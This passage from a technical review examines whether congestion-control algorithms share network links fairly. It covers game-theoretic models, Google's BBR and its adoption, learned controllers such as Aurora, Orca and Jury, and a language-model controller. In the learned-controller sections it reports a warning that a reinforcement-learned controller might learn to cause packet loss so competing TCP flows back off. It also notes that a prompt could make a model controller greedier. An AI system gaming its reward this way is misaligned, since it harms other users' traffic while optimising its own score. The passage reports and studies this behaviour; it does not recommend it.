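Even if each sender opened a thousand connections, traffic would little more than double, because TCP connections that lose so many packets spend much of their time waiting for timers to expire. A 13% loss rate would still ruin a phone call on the same link.

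The price of anarchy is bounded if users also incur a penalty for sending. Suppose a delivered packet is worth 1 and each packet sent carries a penalty of β. Sending stops being worthwhile when fewer than a fraction β of the packets arrive. If β is 0.5, losses stay below 50% and users send less than twice as much traffic as necessary. Zhang and colleagues interpret the penalty as limited resources or as social responsibility. Both have the same effect in the equations, so the result doesn't show which one restrained real users. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for keeping connections open, users with more powerful computers got more of the link.

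### When selfish users pay for bandwidth

The best-known reassuring result comes from a game in which users pay money. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis extended Kelly's pricing model to users who anticipate their own effect on the price. Each user offers a payment and gets a share of the link equal to its share of the total payments. These users offer less than the users in Kelly's model, because a higher offer also raises the price of the bandwidth they would have got anyway.

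Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that selfish behavior reduces total utility by at most a quarter. The proof assumes that the link's capacity is fixed, that more bandwidth always helps but each extra unit helps no more than the one before, and that users can measure its value in money. On a network, users make a separate offer for each link.

A simple case comes arbitrarily close to the limit. One large user values a link of capacity 1 at 1 per unit, and a crowd of tiny users values it at 0.5 per unit. The best outcome gives the whole link to the large user, for a total value of 1. Each tiny user barely affects the price, so together they keep it at 0.5, the value they place on a unit. The large user anticipates that paying more will raise the price. With a share x of the link, it gets only (1 − x)/0.5 more capacity per extra unit of payment. It values capacity at 1 per unit, so it stops increasing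 its payment when (1 − x)/0.5 = 1, which gives it half the link. The total value is then 0.5 from the large user plus 0.25 from the tiny users, or 0.75.

If capacity isn't fixed and each link's cost rises with its load, the loss is at most about 34% of net utility, which is total utility minus the cost of the links.

### Why the results conflict

| Analysis | What senders choose | What restrains them | Selfish outcome |
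|---|---|---|---|
| Shenker, first-in, first-out | Rate | Waiting packets | Never efficient |
| Dutta and colleagues, drop-tail or RED | Rate | Nothing | No equilibrium |
| Akella and colleagues, Reno with drop-tail | Increase and decrease | Timeouts | Fairly efficient |
| Akella and colleagues, SACK | Increase and decrease | Very little | Very inefficient |
| Zhang and colleagues | Number of connections | Nothing, or a cost of sending | Unlimited or limited waste |
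| Johari and Tsitsiklis | Payment | Money | At most a quarter lost |

Most of the disagreement comes from the third column. Johari and Tsitsiklis divide the link's capacity with the same formula as a first-in, first-out queue, but use payments in place of packets. Internet users don't pay for each extra packet, so we can infer little about the Internet from their bound.

The models also measure harm differently. A single link can deliver data at full capacity while its users send ten times too much, which counts as harmless in a model that measures only total goodput but as very harmful in one that measures wasted packets or delay.

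Selfish senders can also waste capacity on duplicate packets. *A game theoretic comparison of TCP and digital fountain based protocols* (López, Fernández and Cholvi, 2007) simulated a shared link of 100 kilobits per second on which selfish hosts ran TCP with a fixed timeout of 0.4 seconds. Each host gained by becoming selfish, but when all of them did, the link carried so many duplicates that they got much less than if all had followed the rules. The paper then considered hosts that avoided duplicates by sending erasure-coded packets at full speed. Each host still had a reason to switch, but when all of them switched, they did about as well as when all had followed TCP's rules. The model has only one bottleneck, so it leaves out dead packets.

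### Whether repeated play explains restraint

Senders use the Internet over and over, and people who would cheat in a single game may cooperate in a repeated one. Suppose Alice and Bob each slow down until the other fails to, and then never slow down again. Cheating brings 9 megabits per second once and 3 in every later round, while cooperating brings 5 every time. If the chance of another round is δ, cooperation pays when

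5/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least two thirds.

*On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) explains TCP as a repeated game in which congestion control is a Nash equilibrium because senders cooperate on condition that others do. Ordinary Internet users can hardly meet that condition because, as Floyd and Fall pointed out, they know nothing about the others at their bottleneck. If one of 1,000 flows becomes ten times as aggressive, each of the others loses less than 1% of its bandwidth, too little to notice among the usual variations. TCP also doesn't retaliate against a cheat, but just slows down.

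Repetition doesn't help if senders learn only from their own results. Chung and Pyrga modelled senders that know nothing about the others and remember only some recent rounds. Each sender usually repeats the window size that worked best for it in those rounds, but occasionally picks one at random. Under drop-tail, these senders settle at the same overloaded equilibrium as fully informed players. They reach fair shares without overload only if the router drops packets from the flow sending the most.

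The repeated game fits operating system makers better, because there are few of them and they can test each other's software. If one of them released a more aggressive TCP, the spiral that Floyd feared could soon erase its advantage.

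## What large firms did when free to choose: BBR and QUIC

Large web companies such as Google, Netflix and Amazon control the servers they send from, so they can change their congestion control without waiting for an operating system maker. Their choices are therefore the best test of whether the norm restrained anyone free to ignore it. In 2016 Google published BBR (Bottleneck Bandwidth and Round-trip propagation time), whose first version largely ignored packet loss. Van Jacobson, who had devised the 1988 remedy with Karels, later co-authored the second version.

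### How a company can change the rules alone

Google had taken a smaller step of this kind a few years earlier. The IETF's rules let a new connection send three or four packets before the first acknowledgement came back. In 2010 Google engineers proposed raising the limit to ten, after web responses arrived about 10% faster on average in trials on the company's own servers. With the higher limit, a response of ten packets, about 15 kilobytes, takes one round trip instead of three. Gettys objected that browsers opened many connections at once, and each would send the larger burst. With six connections, the first burst grows from 18 packets to 60. Linux adopted the new limit in 2011, and the IETF published it as an Experimental specification in 2013.

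QUIC made such changes easier. Unlike TCP, it usually runs inside the browser or server program, so a company can replace its congestion control in an ordinary software update. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) examined 11 QUIC programs, each with its own version of CUBIC. Earlier tests had scored how closely these versions matched the one in Linux, with results from 0 to 0.95. Two programs that nominally use CUBIC may therefore compete for bandwidth quite differently.

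A company can use BBR without QUIC by installing it in the operating system of its own servers. QUIC matters more for uploads, where the user's browser or app is the sender. In 2023 only about 9% of the 20,000 popular websites in the survey answered requests over QUIC, but its users included very large companies such as Meta, which already used it for 75% of its traffic.

### How BBR works

Reno and CUBIC speed up until a queue overflows, whereas BBR tries to find the right speed by measuring the path. It estimates the available bandwidth from the highest rate at which its data has recently arrived, and the round-trip time without queues from the lowest recent measurement. Multiplying the two gives the bandwidth-delay product (BDP).

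Version 1 works as follows:

1. At the start, the sender doubles its rate every round trip until the delivery rate stops rising.
2. It then slows down until only one BDP of data is in transit, which drains the queue it has just built.
3. For most of the connection it repeats a cycle of eight round trips. It sends at 1.25 times the estimated bandwidth for one round trip, at 0.75 times for the next, and at the estimated rate for the other six.
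4. If ten seconds pass without a new lowest round-trip time, it cuts the data in transit to four packets for at least 200 milliseconds, so that the queue can empty and it can measure the path again.

The sender also never has more than two BDPs of unacknowledged data in transit. The designers included this cap to handle networks that delay acknowledgements or deliver them in bunches.

On an otherwise idle path of 100 megabits per second with a round-trip time of 40 milliseconds, the bandwidth-delay product is 500 kilobytes. The sender adds 125 kilobytes to the queue during the round trip in which it sends faster, and the queue drains during the one in which it sends slower. This lets the sender find any spare capacity while keeping the queue short.

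### Why BBR takes bandwidth from CUBIC

When BBR shares a full link with CUBIC, however, BBR's probe at 1.25 times its estimated bandwidth overflows the queue, and both kinds of flow lose packets. CUBIC slows down in response, but BBR version 1 ignores the loss. Because more of its data got through during the probe, it raises its bandwidth estimate. This repeats until BBR reaches its cap of two bandwidth-delay products of data in flight.

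Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues showed in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019) that this cap determines BBR's share of the link. Suppose the link has capacity c, its large queue of q packets is always full, and the CUBIC flows together get a share p of the capacity.

- BBR's bandwidth estimate is (1 − p)c.
- When BBR empties its part of the queue to measure the round-trip time, CUBIC's pq packets are still there. The lowest time it can measure is therefore about pq/c, which is much too high.
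- The cap is twice the product of these estimates, or 2p(1 − p)q.

BBR's packets fill (1 − p)q of the queue. That amount stops growing when it equals the cap, which happens when p = 1/2. The calculation does not depend on the number of CUBIC flows, so BBR takes about half the link whether it competes with one CUBIC flow or sixteen.

BBR's average share is somewhat lower because it almost stops sending while it measures the round-trip time. For a 10-megabit link with a 40-millisecond round trip and a buffer of 32 BDPs, the fuller model gives about 44%. In the experiments, one BBR flow sharing such a link with 16 CUBIC flows took about 40% of it. Each CUBIC flow got less than 4%, compared with the 6% that equal sharing would have given it.

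According to slides by Ware and colleagues, Google had presented an early test on a similar link in which one CUBIC flow got 60% of the bandwidth and one BBR flow got 40%. BBR's 40% was less than an equal share only because it had a single competitor.

The first version of BBR was harsher when buffers were small, and its probes could nearly starve CUBIC flows. *BBR v2* (Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a presentation by Google's engineers, lists low throughput for competing Reno and CUBIC flows first among version 1's issues.

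### Google's reasons

*BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2024), a specification that Google engineers are writing with a colleague from Meta, says that BBR gets much higher throughput than Reno or CUBIC where buffers are small or packets are lost at random, and that it keeps queues much shorter where buffers are large.

Neal Cardwell of Google explained the first point in a mailing-list thread, *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Taht, 2022). Short transfers, such as web pages, keep arriving at a busy link and causing losses. On a 30-millisecond broadband path where a flow's fair share is 25 megabits per second, CUBIC cannot use that share if losses come more often than about every two seconds. Cardwell agreed that established flows should make room for newcomers, but objected that Reno and CUBIC make the same cut for any round trip that contains a loss.

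Other companies had similar experiences. A large content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites close to their users, found that transfers finished sooner with BBR, especially large ones (APNIC, *BBR evaluation at a large CDN*, 2019). Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify most often cited better throughput as their reason for switching (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, 2022).

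A flow can gain throughput by using idle capacity or by taking capacity from other flows. Cao, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *When to use and when not to use BBR*, found that BBR often did well under the same conditions in which it was unfair to competing flows. Tests with a single flow separate the two better. De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua (2026), in *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet*, measured downloads over SpaceX's satellite network from servers in six cities. Even with one flow running at a time, BBR version 3 was much faster than CUBIC from most of the cities. Other Starlink customers may have been sharing the capacity, but satellite links also lose packets for reasons unrelated to congestion, and CUBIC slows down for those losses too.

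### How many companies switched

*The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (Mishra, 2020) covered the 20,000 most popular websites between July and October 2019 and found BBR or a Google variant of it on 22% of them. Among the top 250 sites, BBR was already more common than CUBIC. Mishra and Sun, who worked on the census, estimated that BBR carried more than 40% of traffic, and they expected some form of it to replace CUBIC as the most common algorithm overall.

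Four years later BBR had not taken over. The Nebby survey, run from June to October 2023, found CUBIC on 41% of the sites when measured from Ohio and BBR on 15.5%, down from 18% in 2019 by the same team's count. Some companies chose differently by region. Amazon's site used BBR everywhere the team measured except Mumbai, where it used CUBIC. The survey also identified the algorithms of the sites that carry the most traffic:

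| Service | Share of Internet traffic | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.9% | BBR version 3 |
| Netflix | 13.7% | Reno |
| Facebook | 6.5% | CUBIC |
| Apple | 4.6% | Akamai's own |
| Disney+ | 4.5% | CUBIC |
| Amazon | 4.2% | BBR version 1 |
| TikTok | 3.9% | Akamai's own, or similar |
| Prime Video | 2.7% | BBR version 2 |
| Hulu | 2.4% | Akamai's own |

Services using Reno or CUBIC carried about 25% of all traffic, and those using BBR about 21%. Netflix had as much to gain from a more aggressive algorithm as almost anyone, yet it used a version of the oldest one in the table. It may have lost little by doing so, since a video stream needs only a limited rate and its player opened up to five connections at once.

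*CCAnalyzer* (Ware, Philip and colleagues, 2024), a second survey from 2023, tested 10,000 popular sites and could match about a third to a known algorithm. Of those, 87% used BBR version 1, including nearly all the matched sites hosted by Cloudflare and Akamai. The Nebby team, by contrast, had found many Cloudflare sites moving from BBR to CUBIC, and Akamai using an algorithm of its own. The two teams used different site lists and methods, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. Both surveys found BBR and CUBIC in use at large companies.

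### Whether everyone will switch

In their 2022 paper, Mishra and colleagues predicted that BBR would stop spreading before it replaced CUBIC, because the combined share of BBR flows is capped. Suppose ten flows share a 100-megabit-per-second link and the BBR flows get 40 megabits per second in total, however many there are.

| BBR flows | Rate of each BBR flow | Rate of each CUBIC flow |
|---|---|---|
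| 1 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 15 |

The first sender to switch to BBR gains a lot. Once four flows use BBR, no flow can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium with both algorithms in use. A CUBIC flow that switched to BBR would drop from 10 megabits per second to 8, and a BBR flow that returned to CUBIC would get 8.6. In the paper's more detailed model, BBR's combined share grows as more flows switch, but too slowly to preserve each BBR flow's advantage.

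The researchers ran different mixtures of up to 50 flows and found such equilibria roughly where the model predicted. Larger buffers favoured CUBIC. When round-trip times differed, the flows with the shortest times did best with CUBIC and the others with BBR. Queuing delay barely fell until every flow used BBR. A company that switches alone therefore cannot get the short queues that Google promises, at least where it shares a queue with CUBIC.

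Cardwell objected that the model describes only long transfers that have settled into steady rates. He wrote that BBR was meant to withstand the losses that come and go with short flows, not to beat CUBIC in the steady case. If such losses are common, CUBIC may remain slower even after most senders have switched to BBR. *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance* (Srivastava, Fund and Panwar, 2023) also reported experiments suggesting that a mixture of the two algorithms would not last in part of the network.

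The Nebby survey notes that the stalled adoption it found fits the 2022 prediction, but this is weak evidence for the prediction. Only about half of the sites were on both the 2019 and 2023 lists, and one hosting company's decision can change the algorithm used by hundreds of sites at once. The model behind the prediction also assumes that companies respond to competition for bandwidth, which may be rare on real links.

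### Versions 2 and 3

Google released BBR version 2 in 2019 and version 3 in 2023. Both respond to packet loss. If packets are lost but data still arrives at the same rate, version 2 slightly reduces the amount of data in transit. If the delivery rate has also fallen, it cuts its sending rate substantially. Version 3 fixed errors in how flows converge on their shares of bandwidth. Cardwell (2023), in *Linux TCP BBRv3 open source release and IETF 117 talk video*, warned that many conclusions about version 2 would no longer apply.

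Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, tested all three versions against a single CUBIC flow.

| Version | Share with a small buffer | Share with a large buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than fair | Less than fair |
| 2 | Less than fair | Less than fair |
| 3 | Close to fair | Less than fair |

Five BBR version 3 flows shared the link with five CUBIC flows slightly less fairly than version 2 did, but more fairly than version 1. Another group had found version 3 less fair than version 1 when the buffer was small. Sarpkaya and colleagues attribute this to that group's longer round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, which makes CUBIC slow to recover after each loss. At about 30 milliseconds, CUBIC recovers before BBR can take over the link's bandwidth.

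Other recent tests are similarly mixed. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) reports that BBR could coexist with CUBIC on a 100-megabit home network. In the Wi-Fi tests with FQ-CoDel described earlier, BBR version 3 got significantly more bandwidth than CUBIC. De Silva and colleagues ran nine algorithms at once over Starlink in April 2026. In the downloads, version 3 generally got more bandwidth than CUBIC but less than version 1.

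BBR's and CUBIC's shares of a link can also swing widely around their averages. In *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) traced these swings to how BBR version 1 measures the round-trip time. If CUBIC's window is large during a measurement, the queue does not empty and BBR's estimate is too high, by 34% in one experiment. This raises BBR's cap for the next ten seconds, and BBR takes bandwidth from CUBIC. At a later measurement the queue is empty, so BBR gets a correct estimate and slows down, and CUBIC grows again. In tests with ten flows, the swings occurred when one to five flows used BBR, which is also when BBR's share was most excessive. Versions 2 and 3 reduce the swings, but Scherrer and colleagues still found drawbacks in their fairness or responsiveness.

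### Judging an algorithm by the harm it does

These results are hard to turn into a verdict, because equal shares are a standard that CUBIC itself does not always meet against Reno. In 2019 Ware and her colleagues proposed measuring harm instead. If a flow's throughput is x without the newcomer and y with it, then

harm = (x − y)/x.

For delay, the corresponding formula is (y − x)/y. A new algorithm passes if it harms existing flows no more than they already harm one another. The IETF's 2025 rules for new algorithms use a similar test.

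On a 10-megabit link, a lone CUBIC flow drops from 10 to 5 megabits per second when a second CUBIC flow joins, a harm of 50%. If a BBR flow joins instead and takes 40% of the link, the harm is only 40%, so BBR passes. If 16 CUBIC flows already share the link, each gets 0.63 megabits per second. Another CUBIC flow lowers that to 0.59, a harm of 6%, but a BBR flow that again takes 40% of the link lowers it to 0.38, a harm of 40%, so BBR fails badly. The result therefore depends on which situations the tests include.

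The Prudentia project tested whole services by running pairs of real ones, including video and file-sharing services, over one link in a laboratory. The losing service got about 70% of its fair share on average. The congestion control algorithm was only one cause. The file-sharing service Mega, for example, combined BBR with the parallel connections described earlier. Mishra and colleagues found that a CUBIC flow could also slow down a BBR flow, as when Apple's video site sent a banner advertisement over CUBIC and the video over BBR.

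### Defection, renegotiation or progress

The case for calling BBR a defection rests on version 1. Google deployed it without the IETF's approval, even though a single flow could take 40% of a link it shared with sixteen others. Google suffered no penalty, and other companies copied it to get more throughput. Milder versions followed, but of the sites that used version 1 in 2019 and appeared in the 2023 survey, 86% still used it. Inertia may explain this better than greed, because Linux included version 1, while anyone who wanted version 2 had to get it from Google's own code.

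Google's next steps look more like a renegotiation of the norm. It presented the flaws of version 1 to the IETF, made later versions respond to loss, and brought the design to a working group, which is meant to publish it as an Experimental specification. In slides for a 2025 IETF meeting, the BBR team asked others for performance data and a second implementation of a proposed change. But Google still acted before consulting others. The Nebby team found version 3 on Google's sites in June 2023, before the company had announced it. People whose CUBIC flows lost bandwidth had no say at any stage.

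BBR was also a technical advance. CUBIC slows down after a few scattered losses, which wastes capacity on satellite links and very fast paths. A strict rule against outpacing standard TCP would have left that capacity unused.

Version 1 of BBR is best described as a defection from the rule of equal shares, though nothing suggests that Google intended to starve other traffic. The later versions moved partway back toward the rule, and all three improve performance on difficult paths. The norm did not stop Google from deploying version 1, but it may have influenced the revisions, since Google made its algorithm less aggressive without any threat of punishment. Google may also have acted out of self-interest, because version 1 caused heavy losses in small buffers and the retransmissions affected its own users too.

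## Whether machine-learned congestion control stays fair to older flows

Google's engineers could make BBR respond to packet loss because they had written its rules. In a learned algorithm, people choose the goal and a computer searches for the sending rule that best meets it. That rule will include something like TCP's halving of its sending rate after a loss only if the designers build it in or the search finds that backing off helps meet the goal.

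### How a learned controller works

Aurora, which Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, is a simple example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. A small neural network resets the sending rate at regular intervals:

- Its inputs are three measurements from each of the last ten intervals: how fast the delay is rising, how the delay compares with the lowest so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged.
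- Its only action is to change the sending rate. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 lowers it by about as much.
- Its reward during training is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

This reward does not measure how much capacity other flows get. Suppose Aurora and another flow share a link that carries 400 packets per second. With an equal share of 200, a latency of 0.1 seconds and no losses, Aurora's reward is 1,900. If Aurora takes 350, leaving the other flow only 50, and latency rises to 0.2 seconds and losses to 5%, its reward is 3,200. The equal share would give a higher reward only if losses at the higher rate exceeded 70%.

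Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with a single sender, so it never competed with other traffic during training. They warned that it might treat TCP unfairly, and that training it alongside TCP could make it less fair, because it might learn to cause occasional packet loss to make TCP back off.

### From Remy to Orca

The first well-known computer-designed congestion-control algorithms were optimized partly for fairness. *TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) presented Remy, a program that generates such algorithms. The designer describes the expected links and traffic, and Remy searches for a few hours to find sending rules that maximize the total score of all the simulated flows. Each flow's score is an α-fair utility of its throughput minus a similar term for its delay. With α = 1, a rule that halves one flow's throughput improves the total only if it more than doubles another's.

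On a simulated link with eight senders, Winstein and Balakrishnan measured a median throughput for Remy 1.7 times that of CUBIC, with less than a third of the queuing delay. Remy's rules do not change after the search that produces them. More specific assumptions about the network improved the results when the assumptions were right and harmed the results when they were wrong.

PCC, from 2015, learns while it sends. It tries a rate for a short interval, converts the results into a utility, and moves towards rates with a higher utility. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, conceded that this first version was overly aggressive towards TCP. Their replacement, Vivace, uses the utility

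u = xᵗ − b × x × (dRTT/dT) − c × x × L,

where x is the sending rate, dRTT/dT is how fast the round-trip time is rising, and L is the loss rate. The exponent t lies between 0 and 1, and b and c set the size of the penalties.

Dong and colleagues proved that Vivace senders at one bottleneck converge to equal rates. A simplified version without losses shows why. If the senders' rates add up to S on a link of capacity C, the queuing delay changes at the rate (S − C)/C. A sender can no longer gain by changing its rate when

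t × xᵗ⁻¹ − bx/C = b(S − C)/C.

The right side of the equation is the same for every sender, and the left side falls as x rises. Only one value of x can therefore satisfy the equation, so all the rates must be equal. The penalties in Vivace's utility also grow with the sender's rate, whereas Aurora's reward penalizes a given delay equally for fast and slow flows.

The proof covers only senders that use this utility. If each of these senders tolerates random losses of up to 5%, a hundred of them sharing a link can settle at a loss rate of about 4%, because none slows down for losses below 5%.

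Orca, from 2020, is designed to get its fairness from an older algorithm, CUBIC. CUBIC adjusts Orca's congestion window after every acknowledgement, and a learned model makes larger corrections at longer intervals (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, 2025). Two later designs address fairness during training. Sage learns from recordings of existing algorithms, with higher rewards for examples that share bandwidth well with CUBIC. Astraea trains several flows together and rewards them for sharing bandwidth equally.

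### Sharing with CUBIC

In October 2025 Mazilu and colleagues published a comparison of Orca, Sage, Astraea and Vivace with CUBIC and BBR version 3. They ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours on an emulated network with drop-tail queues, and repeated each experiment five times. Orca, Sage and Astraea ran as their designers had trained them. In the main test of fairness to older flows, one CUBIC flow shared a 100-megabit link with one flow using another algorithm, at round-trip times of 20 to 200 milliseconds. The table shows how much bandwidth the other flow took with buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 times the bandwidth-delay product (BDP).

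| Algorithm | 0.2 BDP | 1 BDP | 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Far more than CUBIC | Varies with which flow starts first | Less than CUBIC |
| Sage | More, but erratic | Much less | Much less |
| Astraea | No more in most tests | Less, especially on long paths | Almost nothing on long paths |
| Vivace | Less | Less | Less |
| BBR version 3 | Far more | Far more | Closer to equal on long paths |

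Bandwidth was shared less evenly when there were several competing CUBIC flows. With the smallest buffer and a round-trip time of 30 milliseconds, an Orca flow got about 100 times as much bandwidth as the average CUBIC flow. Astraea got at least 10 times as much, and Sage got anywhere from an equal share to 100 times as much. BBR got two to three times as much. Vivace never got more than the CUBIC flows it competed with.

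Buffer size matters because these algorithms penalize delay. A large buffer lets CUBIC build a long queue, and a learned flow that reacts to the delay gives up its bandwidth. A small buffer adds little delay, so delay no longer makes the learned flow slow down. Much of the apparent yielding to CUBIC is therefore a side effect of avoiding queues. Companies also have a reason to retrain such an algorithm to be more aggressive, since their own users would otherwise get almost no bandwidth when it yields.

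Human design doesn't guarantee fairness either, as BBR's results show. But Vivace, whose utility function people wrote by hand, was the fairest to CUBIC in these tests.

### Sharing with copies of itself

Flows can also share a link unfairly when they all use the same algorithm. With a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, one of two identical Orca flows consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other, while CUBIC flows shared the link much more evenly. Orca's learned corrections to CUBIC evidently disrupted the way CUBIC flows converge to equal shares.

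Vivace flows with equal round-trip times shared bandwidth well, as the proof predicts. When the round-trip times differed, the flow with the shorter one dominated. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to Vivace adjusting once per round trip, so a flow with a shorter round trip adjusts more often.

Astraea came closest to equal shares in most of these tests, even between flows with different round-trip times. *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024), which introduced Astraea, had reported near-optimal sharing, but Mazilu and colleagues got less impressive results. They found that the configuration files published with Astraea turned on fair queuing at the bottleneck, and they suspect that the router had equalized the flows in the original tests.

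### Outside the training conditions

Astraea's training covered round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds. When two flows both had longer round-trip times than that, they shared the link less equally, and when four flows shared a link at 200 milliseconds, the first to start kept far more bandwidth than the others. Sage's training never included a buffer as small as 0.2 times the bandwidth-delay product, which probably explains why it behaved erratically with a buffer of that size.

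Changing conditions caused trouble even for a flow with no competitors. When Mazilu and colleagues changed the link's capacity and round-trip time at random every ten seconds, CUBIC did best, Sage did worst, and Astraea got less than half the available bandwidth. Orca and Astraea compare the current delay with the lowest recorded so far, so they treated a longer path as congestion. Random packet loss, by contrast, slowed CUBIC and BBR badly, while the learned algorithms coped.

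These failures make fairness hard to certify. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced the single test in which Sage's designers had shown it sharing fairly with CUBIC, but Sage behaved quite differently when they varied the buffer size and round-trip time. Engineers can at least read CUBIC's rules to predict what it will do on an unfamiliar link, but a neural network has no such rules to read, so a test provides little evidence about conditions it did not include.

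### Attempts to build fairness in

The obvious remedy is to change the reward. Mbrice and Liu (2026) tried this in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project that used a small simulator. They retrained Aurora in three ways and ran each version against one CUBIC flow. The last column gives the harm to CUBIC, measured as the average fraction of its solo throughput that it lost.

| Version of Aurora | Aurora (Mbps) | CUBIC (Mbps) | Ratio | Harm to CUBIC |
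|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.03 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 24% |
| Four times the penalty for loss | 2.35 | 0.45 | 5.2 | 12% |
| Extra inputs about competing flows | 3.17 | 0.28 | 11.4 | 28% |
| Penalty for exceeding a fair share | 3.24 | 0.25 | 13.0 | 33% |

Only the higher penalty for loss helped. The explicit penalty for taking too much made things worse, perhaps because Mbrice and Liu had tuned it against another Aurora flow. When they multiplied that penalty by 2.5, the retrained flow got 3.1 megabits per second and an unmodified Aurora flow got 0.4. They suggest that the retrained flow had learned to take bandwidth while it was alone on the link, when the penalty did not apply, and then to keep it. None of the retrained versions shared the link with an unmodified Aurora flow as evenly as a second unmodified flow did.

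The ratios overstate the damage, since CUBIC was slow in this simulator even when it had the link to itself. Each version was trained only once, so retraining might change their ranking.

*Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* (Tian, Liao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models trained to share bandwidth fairly fail to do so on unfamiliar links. To share equally, large flows must give way to small ones, so a model needs to know its own throughput. But if it trained only on links of up to 100 megabits per second, its training didn't include the throughput of a 350-megabit link, and its response there is unpredictable. When Tian and colleagues removed the throughput inputs from Astraea and retrained it, it could hardly reach stable shares even on familiar links.

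Their algorithm, Jury, takes the job of sharing away from the learned model. The model sees only changes in delay and loss, which should be much the same for every flow at the bottleneck, and it outputs a range of possible rate changes with midpoint μ and radius δ. A hand-written rule then picks a point in that range:

action = μ + (1 − 2 × share) × δ.

Jury estimates a flow's share of the link from how its throughput responds to a change in its sending rate. Suppose one flow has 20% of a full link and another has 80%. If the small flow sends 10% faster, its throughput rises by 7.8%. The large flow would gain only 1.9%, because it mostly displaces its own packets. With μ = 0 and δ = 1, the rule gives the small flow an action of +0.6 and the large one −0.6, which raises the small flow's rate by 1.5% and lowers the large one's by about as much. Like AIMD, the rule shrinks the gap between the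 flows at any link speed.

Tian and colleagues trained Jury on links of 20 to 100 megabits per second and tested three Jury flows together on links of up to 400 megabits per second. Jury's average fairness index was 0.94, the highest of the eight algorithms compared, and Orca's was 0.91. These figures come only from Jury's designers, because Mazilu and colleagues could not include Jury in their study after finding neither its code nor a clear way to reproduce the results.

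Jury does less to ensure fairness to older flows. It took somewhat less bandwidth than CUBIC on a 100-megabit link, but Tian and colleagues say nothing guarantees this on other links. They also question whether an algorithm should always match CUBIC, because it would then have to perform as badly as CUBIC does on links with random losses.

Other researchers rely less on earlier training. *PolicyCache* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns afresh within each flow, and reports fair sharing across varied networks. *Learning Production-Optimized Congestion Control Selection for Alibaba Cloud CDN* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that selects among existing algorithms for a commercial content delivery network. Each flow then follows human-written rules, although a selector optimized only for speed could still favour the most aggressive algorithms.

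### Language models as controllers

*CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, April 2026) tested how a language model, trained on text that includes material about congestion control, would set a congestion window. A simulated sender gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recent figures for the window, round-trip time and throughput, and the model returned the next window size.

In the first version, the model intervened only when delay was high, and at most once every two seconds, while an ordinary variant of Reno handled everything else. The second version ran the model after every 800 acknowledgements and let it respond to losses. Tests of both versions started with a single flow. On a steady 10-megabit link, the first version delivered 9.99 megabits per second with an average round-trip time of 93 milliseconds, compared with 126 milliseconds for the Reno variant alone.

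In the first version, the model never raised the window, and every time it lowered the window, it cut it by exactly half. Qin and colleagues attribute the halving to networking textbooks in the model's training data. But their prompt capped cuts at 50%, so the model may simply have used the maximum.

Qin and colleagues then tested fairness with three senders on one link. When all three used the second version, they shared the capacity roughly equally. The researchers report that the averages differed by less than 5%, but on one variable link the three flows got 42%, 27% and 29% of the capacity.

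They then replaced one of the three with BBR. They also tried adding a prompt instruction to probe with sudden increases, as BBR does, when the model's throughput and window were low. The table shows the shares on two links whose bandwidth followed mobile recordings.

| Recording | Prompt | First model flow | Second model flow | BBR flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Island | Original | 9.1% | 39.1% | 48.1% |
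| Long Island | More aggressive | 20.5% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Q train | Original | 21.5% | 11.2% | 66.2% |
| Q train | More aggressive | 26.9% | 21.9% | 50.2% |

The model lost bandwidth to BBR because a new competitor and a drop in the link's capacity look alike to a sender. In both cases delay rises and throughput falls, and the model usually responded by backing off. Qin and colleagues report no bandwidth shares for competition with CUBIC, so fairness to the most common older algorithm remains untested. They mention that the first version lost bandwidth to a Reno-type flow, which is consistent with its never increasing its window.

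The original prompt already included instructions to treat all senders fairly and not to back off too much. The extra instruction changed the model's behaviour without retraining and barely raised average delay. A prompt writer who cares only about their own traffic could use the same method to make a controller greedier than its competitors.

Language models can also write congestion control code before any packets are sent. In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had four models each write 3,000 variants of BBR and scored the variants under 408 network conditions. The result is ordinary code that engineers can read and test before deploying it, but the choice of score still determines whether a variant that takes bandwidth from other flows counts as an improvement.

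## File-sharing clients: building the incentive into the protocol

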